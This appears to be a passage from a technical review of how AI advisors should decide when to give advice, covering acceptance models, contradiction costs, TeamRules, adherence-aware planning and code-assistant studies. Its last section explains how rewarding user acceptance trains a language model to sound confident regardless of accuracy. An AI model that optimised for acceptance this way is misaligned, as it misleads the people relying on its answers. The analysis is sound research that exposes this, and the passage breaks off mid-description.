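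The developer can't detect such drift from agreement alone. If radiologists learn from the advisor and q rises from 0.6 to 0.75 while agreement stays at 80%, then p has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2. If the hospital keeps hiding the advice in a small random share of cases, the developer can track q as well as agreement.

### Choosing an advisor without estimating p

A developer can also compare advisors directly. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest assigning several advisors to cases at random, measuring the average outcome for each kind of case, and using whichever recommendation did best for that kind. The average outcome already includes the effects of acceptance, so the developer doesn't need to know p or the person's private information.

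The combined advisor is the best that can be built from the tested recommendations, as long as people respond to each recommendation the same way whichever advisor gives it. But people may be less willing to follow a recommendation to hire from an advisor that recommends hiring nearly everyone. The combined advisor therefore needs its own test before the hospital or company relies on it.

The hiring game shows why such tests matter. One advisor gave no recommendation for some personality types, and would have let a perfectly rational participant decide correctly on 24 of the 25 applicants. Real participants using it were right 80.1% of the time, no better than with the simpler advisor that always gave a recommendation.

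If the records contain only unaided decisions and the true answers, McLaughlin and Spiess propose looking for mistakes that advice could correct. The developer has to assume a minimum value for κ, the ratio of the acceptance rate for right advice to the rate for wrong advice. When both kinds of error are equally costly, the advisor should contradict a certain kind of judgement only if the share of those judgements that are wrong is at least

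1 / (1 + κ)

Suppose radiologists are wrong 40% of the time when they report a nodule in a lung with old scars. If κ is 1, the threshold is 50% and the advisor should make no recommendation. The average acceptance rates in *Beyond AI advice* give a κ of 1.7 and a threshold of 37%, so the advisor should recommend "clear". McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this rule gives the best guaranteed result if the assumed κ is correct, monotonicity holds, people accept at least some correct advice, and the advisor's presence does not worsen the decisions people make for themselves. If the true κ is below 1.5, recommending "clear" on these scans makes the reports less accurate.

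## The cost of checking advice and of being contradicted

Advice that is probably right may still not be worth giving if it takes too much of the person's time. Having two radiologists read every scan improves accuracy, but Wolczynski and colleagues point out that hospitals in the United States have not widely adopted it because of doubts about its cost-effectiveness. It is similarly unclear whether an advisor that keeps contradicting a radiologist improves accuracy enough to justify the extra time.

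### Effort saved and effort added

Under the solving cost, λ, the advisor can save a radiologist the effort of reading a scan. The advice can only add work under the contradiction cost, k, because the radiologist has already read the scan.

The table gives both costs as a fraction of the loss from one wrong decision. The radiologist is right 90% of the time and, in the last column, accepts half of the advice that contradicts them.

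| Cost of effort | Solving cost: radiologist accepts if confidence is at least | Contradiction cost: advisor should contradict if its chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 85% | 55% |
| 0.10 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 75% |
| 0.40 | 50% | 90% |

As the solving cost rises, the radiologist accepts less certain advice without reading the scan, so the advisor has to be reliable on more cases. At a solving cost of 0.40, the radiologist accepts all advice, so the developer can simply train for accuracy. As the contradiction cost rises, the advisor should offer advice less often, and at 0.50 or above it should never contradict this radiologist.

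Which charge to use depends on how the clinic works. If radiologists see the advice first and may skip the full reading, λ fits better. If they must read every scan anyway, the effort of reading is the same whatever the advisor does, and only k matters. A developer who chose the wrong charge might respond to a busier clinic by training the advisor to give advice more often when it should give it less often.

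### When a contradiction is worth its cost

The last column uses the rule from the first section, which follows from comparing two expected losses. Suppose the advisor disagrees with the radiologist on a yes-or-no question and is right with probability q. Counting a wrong decision as 1, the expected loss is q if the advisor keeps quiet. If it speaks, the expected loss is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q + k

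Subtracting this from q gives the benefit of speaking, p(2q − 1) − k. The advisor should therefore contradict the radiologist only if

p(2q − 1) > k

Here 2q − 1 is the expected benefit if the radiologist switches, but the cost k applies whether or not they switch. With q = 0.8 and k = 0.2, the left side is 0.30 when p is 0.5, which exceeds k, so the advice is worth giving. When p is 0.2, the left side is 0.12, so the advisor should not give the advice. If k is as large as p, even advice that is certain to be right isn't worth giving.

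The rule changes when one error is worse than the other. If a missed disease is a loss of M and a false alarm is a loss of 1, an advisor should warn a doctor who thinks the patient is healthy only if p[qM − (1 − q)] > k. With M = 3, q = 0.4, p = 0.5 and k = 0.2, the left side is 0.30, so the advisor should give the warning even though it is probably wrong.

### Training an advisor to weigh the cost

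TeamRules, the rule-based method of Wolczynski and colleagues, builds this trade-off into training. The first version used k when choosing the rules, but the finished advisor then gave advice wherever a rule applied and p was at least 0.5. The later version, in *The Value of AI Advice*, compares the expected loss with and without advice in each case. Suppose k is 0.1. If p is 0.4 and q is 0.95, the left side of the rule is 0.36, which is above k, so the later version gives advice where the first would have withheld it. The later version withholds advice if p is 0.6 and q is 0.55, because the left side is then 0.06, which is below k.

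The method starts with a practice phase in which mistakes do no harm. In some of the practice cases, the person judges first and then responds to advice from an ordinary model. The developer uses these responses to build a model of when the person accepts advice, based on how confident the person and the advisor each are. The developer then trains the new advisor on the remaining practice cases and tests it before anyone relies on it.

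The advisor consists of two sets of if-then rules, one for each answer. A rule might recommend "heart disease" for patients over 60 with chest pain during exercise. The advisor's stated confidence is the share of matching training cases in which the rule gave the right answer. The choice of rule therefore determines both the advice and how persuasive it is.

Rules are either in or out of a set, so gradient descent can't adjust them in small steps. TeamRules uses simulated annealing instead, a random search that becomes more cautious over time:

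1. A standard algorithm generates candidate rules with up to four conditions each. The search starts with no rules, so the person makes every decision alone.
2. At each step, the search picks a training case at random, favouring cases that add more to the team loss. It then adds, removes or replaces a rule to improve the result on that case.
3. The search keeps the change if the total team loss falls. Early on, it sometimes also keeps a change that makes things worse, which helps it escape from solutions that no single change can improve.
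4. After 2,000 steps, it returns the best rules it has found.

One weakness in the decision to speak is that a separate model estimates q from the facts of the case, without using the doctor's judgement. Suppose the model puts the chance of heart disease at 80%, but a doctor who is right 80% of the time thinks the patient is healthy. If their errors are independent, the chance of disease is only 50%, and contradicting the doctor gains nothing. The search partly makes up for this because it tests the rules against the doctor's recorded decisions.

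### Results in different settings

Wolczynski and colleagues compared TeamRules with four alternatives. One was an ordinary rule model that maximises its own accuracy and advises on every case. The other three were versions of TeamRules that left out the acceptance model, the contradiction cost or both. The tests used data on heart disease, loans and employee turnover, and simulated people who were weaker on some kinds of case than others and whose confidence did not always match their accuracy.

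They varied k from 0 to 0.5. TeamRules generally added the most value, and where it could add little, it withheld advice and avoided the losses that the other advisors caused. In one heart disease setting, where the simulated doctor was right 83% of the time and the ordinary model 78%, the ordinary model made the team worse off even when k was 0. In other settings it did so even though it was more accurate than the person. When k was between 0.6 and 1, TeamRules rarely gave advice, while the alternatives caused large losses.

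One simulated doctor was right about 90% of men and 60% of women, but 97.5% confident about both. With k at 0.1, 65% of the advice TeamRules gave that contradicted the doctor was about women, although most patients were men. The doctor was nearly twice as likely to accept advice on women from TeamRules as from the ordinary model. The version without an acceptance model also gave accurate advice on women, but with too little confidence to persuade this doctor. When the researchers made the doctor suitably unsure about women, TeamRules gave more advice and stated lower confidence.

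In another test, a false alarm counted as a loss of 1 and a missed case of heart disease as a loss of 3, and k was 0. TeamRules lowered the average loss per patient by 0.122, compared with 0.002 for the ordinary model. It did this by warning of disease so readily that the doctor made 17.6% more errors in total, nearly all of them false alarms.

At these costs, a warning is worth giving if it has more than a 25% chance of being right. When TeamRules contradicted the doctor about younger patients, it was right 47% of the time. For older patients, whom the doctor diagnosed with 95% accuracy, its contradictions were right only 15% of the time and made the results slightly worse. Estimating q without the doctor's judgement would cause this kind of mistake, but chance errors in a model trained on only 505 cases could also explain it.

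These comparisons show what each part of the method contributes when the acceptance model is good, but not how much real doctors would benefit or what value of k would suit them.

### Learning when to advise

A simpler approach is to give advice whenever the advisor is likely to be more accurate than the person. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) trained such a policy without an acceptance model or a penalty for effort. Participants estimated the chance that a defendant would break the terms of release before trial. The policy used the case, the participant's estimate and an algorithm's estimate to determine whether to show the algorithm's estimate. It was trained on 6,250 estimates from earlier participants.

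In the main experiment, 1,096 online workers each judged 50 defendants. The score is one minus the squared error, so higher is better.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score | Advice adopted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| At random | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| When the learned policy chose to show it | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Only when it was closer to the truth | 0.825 | 72.3% |

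The learned policy showed the estimate in 37% of cases and did better than showing it every time, but its users still scored slightly below the algorithm alone (about 0.80). The last row is a limit that no real policy could reach, because it requires knowing the outcome. It still suggests better timing could bring people well above the algorithm.

Constant advice also changed people's own first estimates. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero, and participants who always saw its estimates almost stopped predicting zero themselves. Participants without advice predicted zero in 10.5% of cases and were more accurate in those cases than on average. Participants with the learned policy also continued to predict zero.

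### Does advice carry more weight when it is rare?

The adoption rates suggest that it might. Among participants who saw advice at random, those who saw less of it adopted it more often (a correlation of −0.23), which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect. But the amount of advice these people saw varied only modestly, and they caution that other factors could explain the much larger gap between constant and occasional advice.

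If the effect is real, it matters for TeamRules, which estimates p in a practice phase where people get advice from an ordinary model. If that model gives advice on every case, the estimate may be too low for an advisor that gives advice selectively. With q at 0.8, raising p from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the largest worthwhile k from 0.18 to 0.42, so a developer who used the lower value of p would train the advisor to withhold advice too often.

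However, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, found that the effect of withholding advice depends on the person. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions. One group got advice every time. The other group was told that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to help, and got none on two decisions. On the last two decisions, where both groups got advice, people who considered themselves financial experts accepted it 53.3% of the time in the group with the selective AI and 38.2% in the group that always got advice. For everyone else, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

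About a quarter of the participants counted as experts, so the two changes roughly cancel out across the whole sample. The researchers attribute the experts' response to the mental burden of repeatedly comparing advice with their own judgement. But on the two decisions where the selective AI stayed silent, the constant AI recommended an alternative that was often no better than the participant's choice. Experts may have tired of these pointless contradictions in particular, and the explanation for the selective AI's silence may have made it seem more trustworthy.

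### A limit instead of a price

A hospital may find it easier to limit how often an advisor speaks than to set a numerical penalty for each contradiction. Giacchetta and colleagues work out the best policy under such a limit. For each case, they estimate how much seeing the AI's support would reduce the person's expected error. The system then shows support in the cases with the largest reductions until it reaches the limit, but never in cases where the estimated effect is harmful. The smallest reduction that qualifies acts as the penalty for showing support.

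This estimate already includes how people respond to the support, so the developer doesn't need separate figures for p and q. If the estimate is wrong, the policy can do worse than showing nothing, but the researchers prove a limit on the damage. For example, if the typical estimation error is 10 percentage points and the system shows support in a quarter of cases, the error rate can rise by at most 5 points.

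In a test that replayed earlier participants' decisions about whether emails were fraudulent, people were correct about 79% of the time without AI support and 76% when they always had it. Showing support selectively, in at most 30% of cases, raised accuracy to about 81%. Showing it where a classifier was least certain never beat showing none, because the AI's answer doesn't necessarily help in hard cases.

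Live tests with 545 participants compared the policy with letting people request support themselves. On a picture task, participants were right 80% of the time with the policy and 77% when they could request support. On an email task, the results did not differ significantly, but participants followed support they had requested 96% of the time and support the policy showed them 85% of the time. An acceptance model fitted to one arrangement may therefore be wrong for the other.

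### What checking costs in practice

Measurements of how AI affects radiologists' reading times are inconsistent. Shin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, timed 11 radiologists reading 18,680 chest X-rays over two months with AI and two months without.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All X-rays | 14.8 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
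| AI found nothing abnormal | 13.1 seconds | 10.8 seconds |
| AI found something abnormal | 18.4 seconds | 18.6 seconds |

The AI saved time when it found nothing and made no significant difference when it flagged a problem. The saving suggests that radiologists looked less closely at X-rays the AI considered normal, which is behaviour the solving cost describes. But *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* (2022) reports that median reading time at a health-screening service rose from 14 to 19 seconds after AI was introduced. Radiologists there spent the extra time on normal X-rays and read abnormal ones slightly faster.

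Neither set of figures separates the cases in which the radiologist and the AI disagreed, so they don't give a value for k, but they do help to judge which values are plausible. Suppose weighing a contradiction takes an extra 15 seconds, about as long as a whole reading. If k were 0.1, ten contradictions would count as much as one wrong report, so avoiding the error would be worth only two and a half minutes of a radiologist's time. Most hospitals would surely spend more time than that to avoid one. Unless contradictions take far longer or delays harm other patients, k should be well below 0.1, near the bottom of the range in the TeamRules experiments.

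Checking advice takes effort as well as time. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues describe a field study by Lebovitz and colleagues (2022) in which radiologists in two of three departments found engaging with AI results so demanding that they stopped using them in their final judgements.

The time programmers spend checking advice is better documented. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) recorded 21 programmers using GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested anything from single lines to whole functions. Immediately afterwards, the programmers watched the recordings and labelled their activities. They had spent 22.4% of the session thinking about or verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity. Including the time they spent editing suggestions, the total was 34.3%.

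These figures are not the net cost of the tool, because nobody did the tasks without it and the suggestions also saved work. They also say little about current coding agents, which produce much more code at a time. But they show that accepting advice can take considerable effort, whereas the threshold rule of Bansal and colleagues treats it as free. If accepting costs v, and the checking catches no errors, the person should accept when

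q ≥ a − (λ − v)/(1 + β)

where a is the person's own accuracy and β is the mistake penalty. Only the effort saved, λ − v, lowers the threshold. When checking takes as much effort as doing the work, the advice has to be at least as reliable as the person.

### What a fixed cost leaves out

A developer who uses a single value of λ or k assumes that every case is equally demanding. In the study by Shin and colleagues, reading time rose with the AI's abnormality score, and rose more steeply when radiologists could see the AI's results. With a fixed value, an advisor contradicts people too rarely on easy cases and too often on hard ones. A developer who can predict the effort each case takes can correct this by replacing k with k(x) in both the training loss and the rule for when the advisor speaks.

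Fatigue is harder to include, because the harm from one contradiction then depends on how many came before it. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues report that acceptance among self-described experts fell over repeated decisions even though the advice was always sound, and that withholding some of it reduced the decline. They also cite Ancker and colleagues (2017), who found that large numbers of alerts made clinicians less likely to accept them. When deciding whether to speak, an advisor should therefore count the harm to acceptance of later advice. TeamRules leaves this out because it adds up a separate loss for each case.

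People can also check advice only partly, or later. Programmers in the Copilot study sometimes accepted a suggestion to see it properly formatted, or to see what the tool would suggest next, and checked it afterwards. For these suggestions, checking took an average of 3.25 seconds up to acceptance, but 15.21 seconds with the later checking included. Programmers went on to edit 53% of them, compared with 18% of those they had verified first. A log that records only the click therefore understates checking time and makes acceptance look more final than it is. Mozannar and colleagues recommend measuring how many accepted suggestions are still in the code after some time, such as ten minutes.

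How much people check can depend on the advice. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a person who sees the advice and then decides how much more information to gather, which takes effort. It evaluates the advice only by the quality of the final decision, not counting that effort, and examines when advice makes the decision worse.

Suppose a radiologist reads scans correctly 95% of the time, with λ at 0.3 and β at 1. Reading a scan then has an expected utility of 0.6, while accepting advice that is 85% reliable has an expected utility of 0.7. Under the threshold rule, the radiologist accepts the advice, and the share of wrong reports triples from 5% to 15%. Team utility rises because it counts the radiologist's effort, but patients are worse off. Before training an advisor on such an objective, a hospital has to decide how many extra errors it would accept to save that effort.

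## Advice in a sequence of decisions

The models so far score each case separately. But a doctor who treats a long illness makes many decisions about the same patient, and today's choice affects which choices are available next month. Good advice therefore has to allow for the chance that the doctor will ignore some later advice.

### Markov decision processes

Researchers usually describe such problems as Markov decision processes. At each step the process is in some state, such as the patient's condition. The decision-maker chooses an action, earns a reward, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A policy gives an action for every state. Its return is the expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5, a reward of 1 counts as 0.5 one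 step ahead and 0.25 two steps ahead. If γ is 0.99, a reward a hundred steps ahead still counts for more than a third of its size. The value of a state is the return from that state onwards. When the rewards and probabilities are known, standard algorithms can find the policy with the highest return.

### Mixing the advice with the usual policy

In the model of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, whose paper appeared in *Management Science* in January 2026, the person follows the advice at each step with probability θ, the adherence level, and otherwise keeps to their usual policy:

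policy carried out = θ × advice + (1 − θ) × usual policy

Finding the best advice is no harder than solving an ordinary decision process, because the developer can build the person's behaviour into the process itself. In the altered process, recommending action a earns θ times the reward of a plus 1 − θ times the reward of the usual action. The chances of reaching each next state are mixed in the same way. If u is the usual action in state s, the value of the state under the best advice is

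v(s) = max over a of { θ [r(s, a) + γ · E v(next state after a)] + (1 − θ) [r(s, u) + γ · E v(next state after u)] }

where r is the reward and E is the expected value. The developer can start with a guess for every v, compute the right-hand side, put the results back in and repeat. Each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less.

Only the first bracket depends on the recommended action, so the best advice in each state is the action that would be best if the person followed it now but might ignore later advice. Partial adherence changes the advice only through the values of later states. If actions don't affect which state comes next, those values don't affect the choice of advice, as in the neutral case described earlier.

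### A plan that does harm when half followed

The paper's main example has five states. Most of the medical labels below are invented, but Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest that State 2 could be a new treatment the doctor is not used to prescribing.

| State | Reward per step | Possible next states | Usual policy | Full-adherence plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First visit | 0 | 2 or 3 | 3 | 2 |
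| 2. New treatment | 0.1 | 4 or 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 3. Standard treatment | 0 | 4 or 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 4. Good outcome | 1 | stays in 4 | – | – |
| 5. Bad outcome | 0 | stays in 5 | – | – |

If γ is 0.5, staying in State 4 forever is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2, so reaching it after two steps is worth 0.50 at the start. The usual policy takes the patient through State 3 to State 4 and earns 0.50. The full-adherence plan goes through State 2 instead, which adds 0.05, and earns 0.55, the most any policy can earn.

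Now suppose the doctor follows this plan about half the time, with θ at 0.475.

| What the doctor does | Chance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Follows both recommendations | 22.6% | 0.55 |
| Starts the new treatment, then returns to habit | 24.9% | 0.05 |
| Starts the standard treatment, then follows the advice | 24.9% | 0 |
| Ignores both recommendations | 27.6% | 0.50 |

The average is about 0.27, little more than half of what the doctor earns without advice. Half of the bad outcomes occur because the plan leads the doctor into State 2, which they handle badly. The other half occur because the plan recommends going from State 3 to State 5. That recommendation is harmless under full adherence, since the patient never reaches State 3, so a developer can correct it without losing anything. An algorithm that finds the best action in every state would do so anyway. The corrected plan earns about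 0.40 at this adherence level, which is still worse than no advice.

Working backwards through the states identifies the best advice. State 4 is worth 2, State 5 is worth 0, and State 3 is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. State 2 is worth 0.1 + θ, because the doctor goes on to State 4 only if they follow the advice. The new treatment is therefore worth recommending only if 0.1 + θ is more than 1, so θ must be above 0.9. Below that level, recommending the usual policy is better.

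| Adherence level θ | Original plan | Corrected plan | Best advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.475 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Partial adherence can also help. If the reward in State 5 is 2 per step instead of 0, the doctor's habit in State 2 is right, and so is the original plan's advice in State 3. A doctor who follows the plan half the time then earns about 0.78, more than the usual policy (0.50) or the full plan (0.55). Partial adherence can beat both policies only when neither is optimal, and here the optimal policy would earn 1.05.

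### How the best advice changes with adherence

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any θ strictly between 0 and 1, there is a process in which the full-adherence plan does worse than the usual policy by an arbitrarily large amount. The proof uses the same five states and lets γ approach 1, so that a bad outcome lasts longer. With γ at 0.99, the usual policy earns 98.0 and the full plan 98.1. If the doctor follows even the corrected plan only 90% of the time, it earns 89.3. Recommending the plan therefore risks losing almost 9 to gain 0.1, and is worthwhile only if θ is above 99.9%.

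The theorem is about total reward, which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. In this example, the loss is never more than half of what the usual policy earns. The loss can be a larger share when plans are longer. For example, if a treatment works only when the doctor follows ten recommendations in a row, a doctor with 90% adherence completes it 35% of the time.

As the adherence level θ falls, the best advice changes in steps, with each plan remaining best over a range of θ. The full-adherence plan is always still best in some range just below θ = 1, so a developer whose users follow nearly all advice can ignore the problem. The width of that range depends on the process.

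The paper also states that recommending the usual policy is best when θ is close to 0. This is true in the five-state example but not in general. If decisions are independent and the usual choice is wrong, the right choice is the best advice at any θ above 0. When θ is near 0, the person will almost certainly handle all later steps in their usual way, so the best advice corrects one decision at a time and doesn't rely on the person following later advice.

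If the developer adjusts the advice to the adherence level θ, higher adherence never lowers the return, and the return is never below that of the usual policy. Neither guarantee applies to a fixed plan. In the table above, for example, the original plan has a lower return at θ = 0.475 than at θ = 0.2.

Adherence may also depend on the advice itself. For example, doctors may accept a small change of dose more readily than a large one. The altered process can include a separate θ for each state and action, and the best recommendation then may not be the best action. Suppose a high dose would improve the expected outcome by 10 points over the usual low dose, but the doctor follows a recommendation to give it only 20% of the time. A medium dose would improve the outcome by 4 points, and the doctor follows a recommendation to give it 70% of the time. Recommending the medium dose gains 2.8 points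 on average, compared with 2 for the high dose.

### Two simulations

The paper tests these ideas on two larger problems, both with γ at 0.99. In the first, an operator decides at each step whether to repair a machine or wait. The machine earns 20 per step while it works, less during repairs and nothing when it is broken. The full-adherence plan is to wait while the machine is in one of its four best conditions and repair it once its condition is worse than those.

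In the second, a patient takes a low, medium or high dose of a drug. Lower doses earn a higher reward because they are less invasive, but the rewards stop if the patient dies. The full-adherence plan uses a low dose in the two healthiest states and a high dose in the other three.

| Problem | Usual policy | Largest loss from recommending the full-adherence plan | Full-adherence plan is best when θ is at least |
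|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | always wait | 13.34% | 0.88 |
| Machine | repair only after a breakdown | 4.01% | – |
| Health | always low dose | 6.52% | 0.82 |
| Health | always medium dose | 0.97% | 0.51 |
| Health | always high dose | about 0% | 0.20 |

The losses, measured relative to the best advice for the same θ, depend heavily on what the person does when ignoring the advice. If the operator never repairs anything on their own, each ignored recommendation may lead to a breakdown, so it is probably better to recommend repairs earlier, while there is still time to repeat the advice. If the operator at least repairs broken machines, ignoring the advice does less damage, and the full-adherence plan loses only about 0.5% as long as θ is above 0.35.

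Real adherence can easily be below these thresholds. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a World Health Organization estimate that adherence to long-term treatment for chronic illness is as low as 50%, and the judges in the two court trials described earlier accepted less than a fifth of the advice that contradicted them. A developer therefore needs to know the usual policy as well as θ. Both simulations assume the developer knows the usual policy, θ, and every reward and probability exactly, so the percentages show what an ideal adjustment could recover in these two problems.

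### When adherence persists

All of this assumes that the person decides afresh at each step whether to follow the advice. Suppose instead that they decide once, at the start, and then either follow every recommendation or none. The expected return is

θ × (return of the advice) + (1 − θ) × (return of the usual policy)

The advisor affects only the first term, so the best advice for any θ above 0 is the full-adherence plan. This plan is optimal again because the doctor never starts the new treatment and then goes back to old habits. In the five-state example with θ at 0.475, it yields 0.475 × 0.55 + 0.525 × 0.50, or about 0.52. It yielded 0.27 when the doctor decided separately at each step, although the average adherence is the same.

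Real people are probably somewhere in between. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet leave open what the best advice is when random adherence is only partly consistent over time, but the five-state example suggests an answer. Let c be the chance that a doctor who followed the first recommendation also follows the second. The corrected plan beats the usual policy if 0.05 + 0.5c is more than 0.5, so c must be above 0.9. The overall adherence level doesn't matter here, so a doctor who starts the new treatment for only one patient in five but nearly always continues it should still get the recommendation.

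A developer with records of past sequences can estimate c by checking how often people who followed one recommendation also followed the next. The developer may also be able to raise c, for instance by asking the doctor to agree to the whole course of treatment before starting it.

### Learning when to speak

A developer usually has to learn θ from experience, and may also want the advisor to stay silent when its advice would add little. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) addresses both problems. At each step, the advisor can recommend an action or stay silent, and adherence can vary with the state and the recommendation. The paper calls staying silent "defer", but the person makes every decision, so this is not the learning-to-defer setting described earlier.

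In their easier case, the developer knows the process and the person's usual policy but not the adherence levels. The algorithm starts by planning as if the person follows all advice. As it observes what the person does, it lowers its adherence estimates but keeps them as high as is plausible given the data. If the person turns out to ignore a recommendation that looked promising, the algorithm tries something else. Chen and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of sequences in which the advice is clearly worse than the best possible. For sequences of H steps, this limit is lower by a factor of H than that of a comparable general-purpose learning algorithm.

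The proof relies on the result that higher adherence never lowers the best achievable return. In the proof, adherence means the total chance that the person takes the recommended action, including the times they would have done so anyway. This is the agreement rate from the section on past records, not the acceptance probability p. With this definition, the result holds only if recommending an action never makes it less likely. If adherence is 90% and the person would have taken the action 99% of the time unaided, recommending it makes it less likely, and that alone makes silence better.

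In the harder case, the developer knows nothing in advance. The algorithm first explores, choosing advice that leads to the states it has the least information about, and then plans. It subtracts a fixed penalty for each piece of advice, even advice that agrees with the person, whereas the contradiction cost k applies only to advice that disagrees. The algorithm can use the same exploration data for any size of penalty. The person can instead set a limit, such as at most three pieces of advice per sequence, which again acts like a penalty.

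Chen and colleagues tested this on a version of Flappy Bird in which a bird crosses a grid, collects stars and must avoid walls. One simulated player chased stars and the other avoided walls. Both followed advice to climb steeply 70% of the time and other advice 90% of the time. With a penalty of 0.3 stars per piece of advice, the advisor mostly left the star-chaser alone in the part of the map with many stars and few walls, and the wall-avoider alone in the part with many walls and few stars. Where there were both, it advised both players.

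The advisor therefore learned where each player was weak. But in tests of the easier case, the algorithms trained on 800,000 games with one player and 200,000 with the other, far more than a real person could play. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) also learns the adherence level and the advice together, by estimating the value of each recommendation from experience. Its tests are also numerical examples.

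### Inferring adherence during the interaction

An advisor that starts with a model of how people behave can learn from far fewer observations. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, use the same mixture of advice and usual policy, but estimate both θ and the usual policy while the person works. The method keeps a probability for each possible combination of the two. At every step it does the following:

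1. It draws several combinations according to their current probabilities.
2. It finds the best advice for each and picks one of these recommendations at random.
3. It observes what the person does and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule.

The chance that the person takes the recommended action is θ + (1 − θ)b, where b is the chance that they would take it under their usual policy. The chance of any other action is (1 − θ) times its usual probability. Suppose θ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and b is 0.25. If the person takes the recommended action, the probability that θ is 0.8 rises from 50% to 68%. If they do something else, it falls to 20%. If b is 1, the person takes the recommended action whatever θ is, so the advisor learns nothing about θ.

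The advisor also has to learn b, which it can't infer from agreement alone. Dieckow and Murena address this by assuming that the usual policy has a simple form. Their simulated users move across a grid towards a target, and certain landmarks attract or repel them. A few moves near a landmark therefore help predict how the user will move elsewhere near it. If real habits are more complex, the estimates of θ could be badly wrong.

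On a map with strongly repellent areas, the method clearly did better than recommending the optimal route when θ was 0.3 or less, and it matched an advisor given the user's parameters from the start. Against a user who moved at random, it did about as well as recommending the optimal route. In another test, users became less willing to accept suggestions as the interaction went on, and the method saved its suggestions for critical states. These are toy problems, and Dieckow and Murena say the next step is to test with people. The method may also have to replan at every step, which would be slow in a large problem.

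*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes an earlier method that infers a user's goals and biases from how they respond to advice. In simulations, users' acceptance of advice rose clearly over the first five interactions, probably because the advisor's model of them improved. Acceptance fell sharply after ten interactions, although the estimate of the users' goals had not become worse. This was probably because few improvements were left to suggest, not because users had lost trust in the advisor.

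People may also reject a good suggestion because they can't judge it. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) studies design tasks in which an assistant proposes changes and the user revises the design step by step. In its model, acceptance depends on how well a proposal fits the user's preferences and on whether the user can and wants to evaluate it. Such an assistant may do better by proposing several small changes than one large change that the user can't assess.

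### When advice uses up attention

Adherence can also depend on the advice a person has already received. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet leave this out because they expect such models to be intractable for complex problems and easy to get wrong. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) uses a problem small enough to solve. A person faces familiar and unfamiliar tasks, the advisor is always right, and θ changes after each piece of advice. If the person would have been right without the advice, θ falls by 30%, so five such pieces of advice in a row reduce it from 1 to 0.17. If the advice corrects a mistake, or the person ignores it and gets the task wrong, θ rises by 30% of its distance from 1.

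The advisor can't observe θ, so it infers θ from the person's results and looks several steps ahead before deciding whether to give advice. The table shows the share of correct decisions in simulations where people without help were right on 30% of unfamiliar tasks.

| Right on familiar tasks without help | Best timing | Always advise | Never advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 55.1% |
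| 90% | 82.5% | 80.6% | 60.1% |
| 100% | 86.6% | 83.6% | 65.1% |

Advising every time works best when people are right on only 80% of familiar tasks, because they still make enough mistakes there to be worth correcting. If they are always right on familiar tasks, the advisor should stay silent on those so that people will listen on the unfamiliar ones. This improves on constant advice by 3 percentage points. The gain grows to about 6 points if θ changes by only 10% at a time, because people then take longer to start listening again.

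This model needs no penalty for speaking, because redundant advice makes the person more likely to ignore good advice later. But the size of that harm depends entirely on the assumed rule for θ, which Steyvers and Mayer have not yet tested on people. The rule also assumes that people can tell whether they would have been right without the advice. Someone who can't may take redundant advice as confirmation and trust the advisor more, in which case staying silent on familiar tasks would help much less.

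## Language models and code assistants trained on acceptance

A chatbot or code assistant gives its advice as text, so whether people accept it depends on its tone, detail and length as well as any stated confidence. Developers can train a language model to change all of these. They can also log whether users accept each suggestion, which makes it tempting to reward the model for acceptance itself.

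### Acceptance as a model and acceptance as the goal

Under the team objective, the goal is a good final decision, and acceptance is the step between the advice and that decision. Training for acceptance itself can produce a very different advisor.

Suppose someone asks a factual question, and the model can state its answer firmly or hedge. The person accepts 90% of firm replies and 30% of hedged ones. A right final answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. If the person rejects the reply, they look up the right answer, and the effort subtracts 0.5 points.

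| Chance the answer is right | Reply | Acceptance | Person's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | firm | 90% | 0.23 |
| 60% | hedged | 30% | 0.41 |
| 95% | firm | 90% | 0.86 |
| 95% | hedged | 30% | 0.62 |

Rewarding acceptance favors the firm reply whether or not the answer is reliable, so the model learns to sound sure of everything. Rewarding the person's payoff favors the firm reply only when the answer is reliable, so the model learns to sound sure when it is probably right.

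Training a model for acceptance comes closer to training it for accuracy when people can judge the advice. If people accepted only right answers, the model could raise acceptance only by being right more often. Programmers can read and run suggested code, but someone who asks a trivia question usually can't check the reply without looking up the answer.

### A simulated listener

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, use acceptance as a model. One language model, the speaker, answers trivia questions, and another, the listener, stands in for a person who doesn't know the answers. Training works as follows:

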